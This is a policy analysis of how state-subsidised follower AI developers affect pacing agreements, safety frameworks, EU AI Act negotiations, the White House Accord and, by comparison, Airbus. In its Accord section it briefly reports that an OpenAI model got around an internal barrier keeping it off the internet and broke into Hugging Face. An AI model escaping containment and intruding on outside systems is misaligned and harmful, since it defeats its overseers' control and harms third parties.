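The last column shows how much time the members gain for safety work, measured as how much later they reach a given level of capability than they would have at full speed. If an outsider continues at full speed, the time the members can gain before it catches up always equals their lead. With a 12-month lead, for example, they could gain 12 months by stopping for 12 months, or by going at half speed for 24 months and making 12 months' progress.

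The members would probably want to speed up again before they had lost their whole lead. If they insist on staying three months ahead of an outsider working at full speed, they can work at half speed for 18 months when their starting lead, *L*, is 12 months, but for only six months when *L* is six months. In this case, halving the lead shortens the agreement by two-thirds.

How long an agreement to slow down can last depends only on the outsider that would catch up first. The Chinese developer Z.ai, for example, was 3.4 months behind the frontier when it released GLM-5.2. If Z.ai stayed outside an agreement and continued at full speed, it would catch members moving at half speed in about seven months. A European developer 12 months behind would need 24 months, or 12 if a subsidy halved its gap. Z.ai would still catch up first, so the subsidy wouldn't shorten the agreement. The subsidy would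 start to matter if the Chinese developers joined and the European one became the nearest outsider. The case against subsidising a developer such as Mistral is therefore fairly weak while China is outside an agreement, and would become stronger if talks with China succeeded.

### What it takes to slow down

A developer may have to cut its research very sharply to move at half speed. In Gan's calibration, a developer that halves the share of its computing used for capability research, from 50% to 25%, takes 22.1 months instead of 18 to get through the period he models, which is an *s* of about 0.81. The slowdown is small because the pace of research rises only with the square root of the computing used, and the total supply of computing keeps growing. By the same formula, a developer would have to cut the share to about 3% to double the time to 36 months.

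Safety standards require much less of a slowdown than a pacing agreement does. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that the company's new monitoring of models in training adds roughly 20% to the inference computing it monitors. If monitoring added 20% to all of a developer's research computing, Gan's square-root rule would put *s* at about 0.91. An outsider at full speed and 12 months behind would then need more than eleven years to catch up. The risk that outsiders catch up is therefore a much stronger objection to a pacing agreement than to a monitoring standard of this kind.

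Some companies have also slowed down without waiting for outsiders to do the same. In 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August it was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. Even if it had stopped all work for two weeks, it would have lost only half a month of lead over an outsider working at full speed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company paused the general release of new advanced models in November. A pause in releases can reduce a company's sales without reducing its technical lead, because it can keep developing models internally. Neither case shows that a company would accept a year at half speed while its rivals kept going.

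Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman want laboratories to agree on how capable their systems may become, with safeguards in place before each step up. Such an agreement would limit capability instead of speed. When members reached a limit, their speed *s* would fall to zero until they met the safety condition, so an outsider advancing at speed *f* would close a lead of *L* months in *L*/*f* months. With a 12-month lead and an *f* of 0.8, members would have 15 months to meet the condition before the outsider caught up.

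Members would also need to know how close everyone is to the limit. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested basing limits partly on perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do. This lowers their perplexity per token, so a naive comparison would make them look closer to the limit than they are. The same problem could distort estimates of how far an outsider is from the limit.

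### Whether outsiders slow down too

If the leading developers slow down under an agreement, followers outside it may slow down too, because they learn from the leaders' research and distil their models, and would have less to learn from. The analysis so far has left out this effect.

Let *d* be the share of the outsider's progress that depends on the leaders' current progress, and suppose it would match their speed if they didn't slow down. Its speed is then *f* = (1 − *d*) + *ds*, and it catches up after

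*L*/((1 − *d*)(1 − *s*)) months.

With a 12-month lead and members at half speed, the outsider catches up in 24 months if *d* is 0, 48 if it is 0.5, 96 if it is 0.75, and never if it is 1. A subsidy that pays for independent research could reduce *d* from 0.75 to 0.5, which would halve the time the members have. Measured leads would not show this change until the members slowed down, because until then the outsider would move no faster than it would have without the subsidy.

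The formula probably overstates how safe the members are. An outsider a year behind can still learn from a year of the leaders' earlier work, so it may not slow down until long after they do.

For its January 2025 paper on the R1 model, DeepSeek trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's outputs, a method called distillation, and another by reinforcement learning without them. The distilled copy scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition and the other scored 47.0%. The researchers concluded that distillation is effective and economical, but that going beyond current limits may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. A follower might therefore use distillation to get close to a leader cheaply but still need its own research to overtake it.

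It is less clear how much real followers depend on distillation. Anthropic's accusation against three Chinese developers doesn't show how far behind they would have been without Claude's outputs. The narrowing gap between leaders and followers doesn't show how much followers depend on distillation either, since the leaders were moving fast and giving them plenty to copy. A better test would be whether followers slow down after the leaders do, but the pauses of 2026 are too short and too recent to tell.

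Members can influence *d* through what they release. Pausing releases keeps new models away from anyone who wants to distil them, but doesn't affect models already on sale. Publishing findings has the opposite effect on *d*. Sharing all findings would remove the leaders' reason to race one another, but Gan notes that published findings also reach foreign rivals. Members might do better to share research only among themselves, which would be harder with more members.

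Outsiders might also slow down by choice if a less intense race gives them less reason to hurry. Gan finds that when one developer adopts the pace that would be best for the whole group, its rivals also slow down, but by less. He warns that their response depends on how the winner's prize works and that they may not slow down at all.

### Safety frameworks that depend on rivals

Some companies have written their concern about outsiders into their safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, and requires safeguards at each. If another frontier developer builds or releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own safeguards against that type of danger.

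It first has to "rigorously confirm" what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer". The last condition would require little if the rival's model had no effective safeguards, because almost any safeguard would be more protective.

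Another provision, which doesn't require an announcement, has OpenAI's safety advisers consider the existing risk from other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds when they decide whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. A mid-tier developer could affect this decision even if OpenAI didn't regard it as a "frontier" rival. Mistral's Large 4 might affect it because of its cybersecurity results, but it would be a poor reason to relax the safeguards on Astra, which OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes as the company's first model at the Critical level for hacking.

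OpenAI may soon change these rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company announced in August 2026 that it was revising the framework, though it still used the framework to classify Astra in September.

Anthropic has gone further in making its commitments conditional. Until the third version of its policy took effect in February 2026, the company was committed to reducing its own models' risks to acceptable levels whatever other developers did. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it can't commit to the stricter measures on its own, but it has made some commitments to follow them if it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

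Anthropic's reason is that if careful developers paused while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". A mid-tier developer could set the pace only if it caught up, so the argument applies mainly to other frontier companies. However, a subsidised developer that counted as "relevant" could keep the stricter commitments from taking effect by refusing to match them. Anthropic also notes in the current version that the situation it fears has not yet arisen, so the prospect of less careful rivals was enough to make it change the policy.

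Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi reads the change as permission to release potentially unsafe models if someone else has done so first. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the policy research institute GovAI, is more sympathetic. It treats honesty about constraints as better than a promise a company won't keep, but raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, one outsider could indirectly weaken commitments even at companies it doesn't compete with directly.

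Google DeepMind and Meta also made their frameworks depend on other developers in February 2025. Google DeepMind warned that its adoption of safeguards might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not specify how capable those developers had to be, so a mid-tier developer's refusal could count, although Google would decide how much weight to give it. Meta reserved its highest risk category for models that would uniquely enable a catastrophe, so a new Meta model might no longer qualify once any other developer had released one with the same dangerous ability. A mid-tier developer could therefore have affected Meta's classification by releasing one unusually dangerous model, even if it was not close to the frontier in general.

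A state-backed developer that stayed outside an agreement could also force the members to spend more on security, even if it never released a dangerous model. Anthropic recommends that developers of AI able to automate research protect their models against the strongest plausible attackers who are outside a credible safety regime. Members of such a regime would therefore have to guard their models against the outsider but not against one another.

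### Models that nobody can recall

A developer outside the agreement creates a more lasting problem if it publishes its models' weights. A company that runs a model only on its own servers can fix the model's safeguards, cut off a user or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, other people have copies and can retrain them to remove the safeguards. The model would still be available even if the developer later joined the agreement.

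Many of those copies are held by people who had no part in making the original. Longpre and colleagues found that one online community, which repackages other developers' models, accounted for 16.4% of downloads of recent models on Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek's own account. Taking down a developer's original files would leave the repackaged ones available.

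Open-weight releases also limit how long the leaders' safeguards are useful. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Those safeguards lose much of their value once an open-weight model can give the same help. If a subsidy cuts an open-weight developer's lag behind the leaders on a dangerous ability from 12 months to six, governments and companies have half as long to prepare, whether or not the leaders have agreed to slow down.

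Publishing a model can also help other outsiders catch up. If a developer four months behind the frontier publishes its model, a developer 12 months behind can start from that model instead of its own. The second developer may not be able to improve the model as quickly as the first, but it has saved up to eight months. A subsidy for one open-weight developer can therefore reduce *L* for several others that receive no public money.

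The danger a new model adds depends on which models are already available. Most people who wanted a capable model without restrictions already had better choices than Large 4 when Mistral launched it. Its results on software flaws matter more, because an attacker might prefer it for that work and a defender could use it to fix the flaws first. Published weights also make an outsider's progress easier to judge, since members can test the model themselves.

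## Which developers have accepted safety rules, and what their governments did

A developer outside a pacing agreement is less of a problem if it follows good safety rules anyway. According to the fourth premise, subsidised entrants don't do so readily enough to make up for the difficulties they cause. Developers have had several chances to accept common rules since 2024, and Mistral and other mid-tier developers have signed up to them about as readily as the leaders. But by June 2026, Mistral and the Chinese developer Z.ai had not published the safety frameworks they promised in 2024.

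### The commitments and who signed them

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which are voluntary. Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would judge and manage severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025. The first sixteen signatories included Mistral, Z.ai (then Zhipu), Canada's Cohere, South Korea's Naver and G42 of Abu Dhabi.

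The European Commission published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. Signing is voluntary and gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security. Under the safety chapter, developers must report a serious incident within 2 to 15 days, depending on its severity, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

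The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in 2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They agreed to tell one another about security flaws, threats to their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the Forum announced that members had shared such information, but it did not say which companies had shared what. In December 2024, seventeen companies in China, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments that the country's AI Industry Alliance had drawn up.

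The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) compares how nine developers behave. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from AI, asked seven outside experts to grade the developers on evidence up to 3 June 2026. The grades cover safety practice in general, so they are only a rough guide to whether a company keeps a particular promise.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code | Frontier Model Forum | Chinese commitments | White House Accord | Published framework | Future of Life Institute grade |
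|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (US) | Signed | Signed | Member | – | Signed | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI (US) | Signed | Signed | Member | – | Signed | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind (US/UK) | Signed | Signed | Member | – | Signed | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta (US) | Signed | Declined | Member | – | Signed | Yes | D+ (1.32) |
| xAI (US) | Signed | Safety chapter only | No | – | Signed | Yes | F (0.65) |
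| Z.ai (China) | Signed | No public position | No | Signed | No | No | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | No | No public position | No | Signed | No | No | D− (0.87) |
| DeepSeek (China) | No | No public position | No | Signed | No | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral (France) | Signed | Signed | No | – | No | No | F (0.33) |
| Cohere (Canada) | Signed | Signed | No | – | No | Yes | Not graded |
| Naver (South Korea) | Signed | No | No | – | No | Yes | Not graded |
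| G42 (UAE) | Signed | No | No | – | No | Yes | Not graded |

The last three companies are in the table because METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, lists them among the developers with published frameworks.

### Whether subsidised developers sign less or comply less

The signatures give the fourth premise little support. Mistral and Cohere signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU code. Meta, which is not a subsidised follower, refused to sign the code in July 2025, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek signed neither, but both relied mainly on private money, so subsidies are unlikely to explain why they didn't sign.

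Publishing a framework is a better test because it takes some work. Seven of the nine graded developers signed the Seoul commitments, and five of those seven had published a framework by June 2026. The other two, Mistral and Z.ai, are also the only ones of the seven that took state investment to help them catch up. If state investment had no bearing on publishing, the chance that the two that hadn't published would be exactly these two would be 1 in 21, or about 5%.

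But three other developers with public backing, Cohere, Naver and G42, did publish frameworks. Canada promised Cohere up to C$240 million for computing, South Korea chose Naver as one of the developers it would support in 2025, and a sovereign fund in Abu Dhabi owns part of G42. Adding these three makes ten signatories, five of them with public backing, and the chance that both failures would fall among those five is 22%. This comparison isn't neutral either, since METR's list includes only companies that published. The answer depends on which three companies are added, so there are too few cases to settle the question.

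Bpifrance already held shares in Mistral when it missed the deadline, but the larger public investment, from the Scaleup Europe Fund, came 19 months later and can't have caused the delay. The lack of a published framework doesn't prove that Mistral broke the EU code, which requires developers of the most capable models to show their frameworks to regulators but doesn't generally require them to publish the frameworks in full.

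The grades show the same pattern as the frameworks, but only weakly. Mistral came last, which the Future of Life Institute calls a "European dissonance", since the EU leads on regulation. But among the five lowest-scoring developers, the two with state investors (Z.ai and Mistral) average 0.61, and the other three average 0.66. The gap between those five and the top four is much larger, and could be due more to money and experience than to who the investors are.

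Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, similarly said in *The “Safest” AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike* (Krishan, 2026) that it was an open question whether the top three do well because they are American or because they are the richest and have worked on safety the longest. If wealth and experience explain their results, a subsidised follower may improve as it grows. But xAI is American and well funded and still received a failing grade, so money and American ownership don't ensure a good one.

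Mistral told Axios that the index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers can add the safety controls they need (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). This is a fair objection to some indicators, such as whether a developer prevents users from removing its safeguards. It explains less of Mistral's F for current harms. That score relies partly on standard safety tests, and Z.ai and Alibaba, which also publish model weights, each got a C−. Open weights also don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework.

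Openness also raises a developer's score on the index. The five developers that answered the institute's questionnaire received the five highest scores. Careful companies may be more willing to answer, but the answers also give graders evidence of good practice that they would otherwise miss. The institute says it can't easily tell poor disclosure from poor safety work.

China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. Only 31 had a published safety result that the researchers could match to the model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have run other tests in private. The study didn't include American or European releases for comparison, and many of the models came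 out before the Chinese commitments existed.

Law also explains some of the difference between countries. Bengio and colleagues note that a few jurisdictions have started to make voluntary practices legally binding. California already requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027. The Future of Life Institute links the leading companies' fuller frameworks to approaching legal deadlines. Chinese developers face government rules on registering models, and the institute's reviewers criticise them for leaving safety to the government. A company that relies on regulation may publish little and still obey the law, so signatures alone are a poor measure of its behaviour.

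A future agreement may depend more on what developers' leaders think about the risks than on their past paperwork. Peng Zhang, the head of Z.ai, was the only company head in the index to sign an open letter in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, argued in September 2026 that the safety debate was distracting people from failures in how companies develop and release powerful systems, according to International Business Times' *Mistral CEO Takes Aim at OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Both companies have state investors and neither has published a framework, but Z.ai might be easier to persuade that the danger justifies a slower pace.

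The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally if their models became too dangerous. A subsidised developer that matched these leaders would therefore be making a weaker commitment than they made in 2024.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The text fits on one page, with a second page for signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of controls and audits that companies training and releasing frontier models should have:

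1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (whether it behaves as intended) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor.

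The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The Accord mentions that laws may follow, but it contains no penalties, timetable or limit on the speed of development. Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility.

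According to *‘This is a start’* (Stan, 2026), Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, proposed the Accord and circulated the draft. He developed the idea after talking to the Speaker of the House at a state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, helped win support. Microsoft and Amazon sent people to the lunch where the others agreed to the text, but neither signed it.

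No mid-tier or foreign developer signed either. Zuckerberg prepared the text for a White House lunch, not an international negotiation, so this isn't evidence that they would have refused. Microsoft and Amazon are the clearer cases of companies that had the chance to sign and didn't, and neither is a subsidised follower.

Signing required little change from the six companies. Deutscher (2026) points out in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* that they already followed several of the recommended practices. Those practices had sometimes failed. For example, an OpenAI model got around an internal barrier meant to keep it off the internet, then broke into the website Hugging Face. Outside audits could find such weaknesses, but the Accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so their rivals and the public may never know which companies have complied.

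Gan argues that the Accord leaves the race unchanged. Each developer can still decide how much computing to spend on making its models more capable, so it gains as much as before by arriving a month earlier. A voluntary promise to slow down wouldn't help much if only one developer kept it. In his main example, one of three developers nearly stops capability research, and its rivals cut theirs from 50% of their computing to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

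The audits could still make developers safer without slowing them down. If they led every developer to use 25% of its computing for safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe in Gan's example would fall from 75% to about 54%. With a common rule on research as well, the same share would lower it to about 4%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, developers would respond to the lower danger by racing harder, which would cancel a quarter to a third of the benefit.

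Gan is right about pacing, but a reduction of 21 percentage points would be a major success for a safety standard. He also doesn't model how well the audits would work, so we can't tell from his figures whether the Accord will achieve a reduction close to that.

Because the Accord doesn't limit how fast members develop AI, competition from developers outside it gives them little reason to leave. Mistral gains only a small advantage if OpenAI spends money on auditors, but would gain much more if OpenAI stopped training for six months. The Accord could therefore survive the arrival of many subsidised developers outside it, but they wouldn't be audited under it.

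A stronger version of the Accord could have Nvidia, a signatory that makes most of the advanced chips developers need, refuse chips to any company that fails its audit. Experiments with laboratory markets suggest that larger groups cooperate better when they can punish one member instead of ending the whole agreement. The Accord doesn't provide for such a penalty, and Nvidia would lose sales by imposing it.

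### The 2026 calls for pacing

The industry began calling for slower progress before the Accord. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had each endorsed having the option to slow or pause frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, would support a pause. Their support depended on several well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopping at the same time on terms that others could verify. No company offered to stop first, and the proposals didn't specify what would start or end a pause or who would decide.

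Amodei's call in September was more detailed, and Hassabis joined Altman and Musk in supporting it. More than 1,300 computer scientists then signed an open letter that, according to Fudenberg and Koh, asked the US government to back an international effort to develop the tools for pacing. This is a smaller request than an immediate slowdown, and it addresses the need for members of any pacing agreement to check one another's progress. Critics replied that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in the lead.

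The proposals' discussion of foreign developers is mostly about China. Under Amodei's plan, Mistral would be among the companies that coordinate directly with the leaders, while Z.ai would be included only through talks between governments. But whether a follower such as Mistral would have to join before the leaders slowed down depends on what counts as a "well-resourced" company. If every such company has to agree, each has a veto, and a subsidy that makes a follower well-resourced adds another. The subsidy changes little if the leaders need only one another and the strongest Chinese developers to agree.

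According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, proposed that the United States use its lead to build an international body for AI safety, possibly with China as a member. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Such a body could admit countries with mid-tier developers without giving each of them a veto over the leaders' plans.

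The companies have made more progress than the governments. OpenAI and Anthropic have both paused some of their work, though not for long enough to test a pacing agreement. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that Trump turned down cooperation with China in early October, even though his summit with Xi had made some progress. The main obstacle to an international agreement in late 2026 was therefore disagreement between the two leading countries, not the arrival of a subsidised third.

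### France, Germany and Italy in 2023

Subsidies might also affect safety rules through politics. A government that owns part of a developer, or has promised voters that the developer will succeed, may argue for weaker rules on its behalf. The best-known case is from the negotiations over the EU's AI Act.

The Commission's original 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as hiring and policing, and had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared, the European Parliament added some in June 2023. By that autumn, negotiators were close to agreeing on stricter rules for the most capable models. In November, France, Germany and Italy objected to binding rules on the models themselves, and the Parliament's negotiators cut short a meeting in protest.

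The three governments then circulated a joint paper. They wanted the law to regulate how AI is used and leave the developers of foundation models to follow codes of conduct. These developers would publish basic information about each model and would face no penalties at first.

News reports at the time, notably by Euractiv, named Mistral as an influence on the French government and Aleph Alpha as an influence on the German one. Mistral was seven months old. Its adviser and shareholder Cédric O had been France's digital minister until 2022, and Bpifrance held a small stake. Mensch publicly argued that the Act should regulate products, not the models behind them. Aleph Alpha had just announced about $500 million in funding from investors including Bosch and the owner of the supermarket chain Lidl, and Germany's economy minister had welcomed the news.

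Officials openly linked the rules to the industry they hoped to build. Franziska Brantner, a state secretary in Germany's economy ministry, said Europe had to regulate applications instead of the technology if it wanted to compete at the top level. After negotiators reached a deal in December, President Macron complained that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce.

The three governments got only part of what they wanted.

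| | Joint paper, November 2023 | Final AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for makers of general-purpose models | Codes of conduct | Binding duties, with a code of practice as one way to comply |
| Penalties | None at first | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Most capable models | No separate tier of binding rules | Duties to test models, reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft |
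| Open models | No special exemption | Exempt from some paperwork unless they count as posing systemic risk |

The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. In December 2023 observers thought that only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini had passed that threshold, so the strictest duties applied to the leading American developers but not to Mistral. The threshold suited the French government fairly well, but it also preserved the rules that matter most for frontier safety.

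The exemption doesn't last if the subsidised developer catches up. Mistral used 5.9 million GPU-hours for Large 4, which exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ operations if each chip averaged at least 4.7 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, as current chips can. Large 4 is therefore probably subject to the strict rules that France opposed. The Commission can change the threshold as technology develops, so now that the rules probably cover Mistral, France has a new reason to ask for a higher one.

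### Other explanations for the opposition

Italy joined France and Germany although it had no developer comparable to Mistral or Aleph Alpha, which weakens the theory that governments were protecting their national champions. Italy may have been hoping for such a developer, or its government may have disliked the regulation. Either motive could also have influenced France and Germany, even if they had never supported a developer.

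American companies with no European subsidy also wanted lighter rules. *Time* reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied EU officials in 2022 to keep the Act from treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. When Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, along with a €15 million investment, some members of the European Parliament asked whether the campaign for European champions had served American interests. The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't show that Microsoft influenced France's position in autumn 2023.

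Meta's refusal to sign the code also suggests that a large developer with its own money can oppose rules as strongly as a subsidised one. But Meta has no vote in the Council, where EU governments decide on laws, while Mistral may have a government there that shares its view. When a government adopts a national champion's objection as its diplomatic position, other governments can't ignore it as easily as they could ignore the company alone.

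Money is probably a minor reason for a government to do this. If the Commission put €200 million into Mistral, as estimated earlier, and a strict rule cut the company's value by 10%, the Commission would lose €20 million, which is trivial for the EU. Jobs, prestige and the wish to avoid dependence on American suppliers are much stronger motives, and a government can have all of them without owning any shares. France argued for Mistral in 2023, when the public stake in the company was small. A subsidy could still strengthen these motives by keeping the company alive and making its failure embarrassing for the officials who supported it.

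The episode is therefore good evidence that governments will argue for lighter rules when they have a domestic developer to promote, but weaker evidence that subsidies cause them to. It is also only one negotiation, and it still produced binding rules. Shaping a law around one developer carries a practical risk. Germany spent political effort on behalf of Aleph Alpha, which soon left the field for consulting, while the law Germany was trying to change will apply for many years.

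### Delays since the Act

The pressure continued after the Act became law. In July 2025, the heads of dozens of European companies, including Mistral and ASML, asked the Commission to suspend major parts of the Act for two years. Mistral signed the code of practice the following week. A company can agree to follow existing rules while wanting fewer of them, which is one reason to be careful about using signatures to predict how a developer or its government will behave in the next negotiation.

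At first, the Commission refused to suspend the Act. France and Germany then called for a one-year delay to the rules on high-risk uses, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed moving many of them from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. Its official reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. American companies and the US government had also pressed the EU to relax its digital rules, so it is hard to say how much European champions contributed to the delay.

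The delays that Mistral and its government allies won have limited bearing on frontier safety, because they gave more time to AI's users than to its developers. The delayed high-risk rules apply mainly to companies that use AI for purposes such as recruitment or credit scoring. The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later.

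### Governments that back the leaders

The same political incentive exists in the United States, where the developers are already ahead. The Cairo Review reports that in June 2026 Trump expressed interest in public stakes in the leading AI companies, after his administration bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel. His government has resisted new safety rules and favours self-policing. An executive order from the same month rejected licensing and created a voluntary arrangement under which developers give the government access to new models before release.

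Yet the government's shutdown of Anthropic's Fable 5 suggests that a state that depends on a developer may want to control it as well as see it succeed, and control can help safety. China has even more ways to direct its developers, including model registration, purchasing and the allocation of computing power. The Cairo Review argues that China uses these powers cautiously because a takeover might drive away the researchers and slow the work that made the companies valuable.

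It is hard to predict from ownership alone how a state-backed developer will affect a pacing agreement. If its government wants the agreement, it can make the developer comply more reliably than a private board could, and it may attach safety conditions to its funding. If the government opposes the agreement, the other members have to deal with a state instead of a company, and they have far fewer ways to get it to join. France's record up to 2025 suggests it would oppose an agreement that bound Mistral, though no one had yet asked it to accept a limit that also bound OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

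## Subsidised aircraft makers: Airbus, Boeing and COMAC

France had earlier backed Airbus as a national champion against leading American companies. Airbus began in 1970 with government money and now delivers more airliners than Boeing, which is why some people who want a joint European AI laboratory call their proposal an "Airbus for AI". The company's history covers half a century of subsidised competition, long enough to see what happened to the number of makers, agreements between their governments and the safety of flying.

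### How launch aid worked

In July 1967, France, Britain and West Germany launched a project to build a twin-engine airliner with 250–300 seats. American Compass' *How European bureaucrats built the business that beat Boeing* puts the expected cost at $532 million, or about $4.7 billion in today's money, and says no private investors were ready to finance a direct competitor to Boeing. The three governments agreed to pay the entire development cost, according to Works in Progress' *How Airbus took off*.

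Much of the later support was launch aid, a government loan for developing a particular aircraft that the maker repays out of sales. Suppose an aircraft costs €9 billion to develop and governments lend €3 billion of it. Ignoring interest, a maker that repays €4 million per delivery will have repaid the loan after 750 deliveries. If it sells only 300, the governments get back €1.2 billion and lose the rest. Baldwin and Krugman (1988), in *Industrial Policy and International Competition in Wide-Bodied Jet Aircraft*, therefore treat launch aid as effectively equity. Germany also gave its Airbus partner exchange-rate guarantees, as the economist Gernot Klepper describes, which were valuable because airlines pay for aircraft in dollars.

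According to the US government's account of a 2011 World Trade Organization (WTO) ruling, Airbus received about $18 billion in subsidised finance between 1968 and 2006, including $15 billion in launch aid.

Airbus was slow to succeed. It delivered only 57 of its first model, the A300, in the five years from 1974. In 1984 it delivered 48 of the 272 large jets that Baldwin and Krugman count for Western makers, or about 18%. It first delivered more aircraft than Boeing in 2003 (305 to 281), and it delivered more in every year from 2019 to 2025.

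Airbus could take 33 years partly because aircraft designs last. Baldwin and Krugman put the life of a successful design at about twenty years, so a follower has time to finish a competing one and sell it. Mistral's Large 4, by contrast, was already behind when it launched. Airbus is good evidence that patient governments can bring a company to the front of an industry, but weaker evidence that they could do so in one where the state of the art advances every few months.

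### Whether the number of makers rose

After thirty years of subsidies, the market for large airliners had fewer makers than at the start. The United States had three large makers of civil jets in 1970: Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and Lockheed. Lockheed stopped making airliners in the early 1980s, and McDonnell Douglas merged into Boeing in 1997. In Europe, Airbus brought together companies that had previously built their own jets.

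Baldwin and Krugman blame Lockheed's exit from the airliner market mainly on the similarity between its L-1011 and McDonnell Douglas's DC-10, which shared a market too small for both, rather than on Airbus. Airbus probably did more damage to McDonnell Douglas, which was winning few new orders by the time it merged with Boeing.

The argument depends on how many makers there would have been without the subsidy. Baldwin and Krugman think Boeing would have had a near monopoly in wide-body (two-aisle) jets, so in their view the subsidy raised the number of makers from one to two. In a published comment on their chapter, the economist Catherine Mann objects that McDonnell Douglas might have built a competing jet if Airbus had not. In that case, the subsidy replaced an American rival to Boeing with a European one and left the number of makers unchanged.

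Quebec's government invested $1 billion in a more recent entrant, the C Series, a smaller jet made by the Canadian company Bombardier. Boeing responded with a trade complaint in 2017. Airbus took control of the programme the following year and now sells the jet as the A220, so the public money added an aircraft to the market without adding a lasting independent manufacturer.

### What the subsidy did to prices and profits

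Baldwin and Krugman simulated competition between the A300 and Boeing's 767, then ran the model again without Airbus. In their preferred version, airlines that can't buy an A300 in 1979–81 wait for the 767.

| | With Airbus | Without Airbus |
|---|---|---|
| Price of an aircraft in 1984 | $50 million | $69 million |
| A300s sold by 1998 | 398 | 0 |
| 767s sold by 1998 | 573 | 542 |
| Boeing's profit on the 767, in 1974 dollars | $1.0 billion | $6.3 billion |

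The subsidy cost European taxpayers about $1.5 billion in 1974 dollars, with the estimate ranging from $0.3 billion to about $2 billion depending on how sensitive airlines are to price. Boeing sometimes suggested a much higher figure of $10–12 billion. Europe roughly broke even, because its gains from cheaper aircraft matched the cost. The United States lost about $3 billion and the rest of the world gained $1.8 billion.

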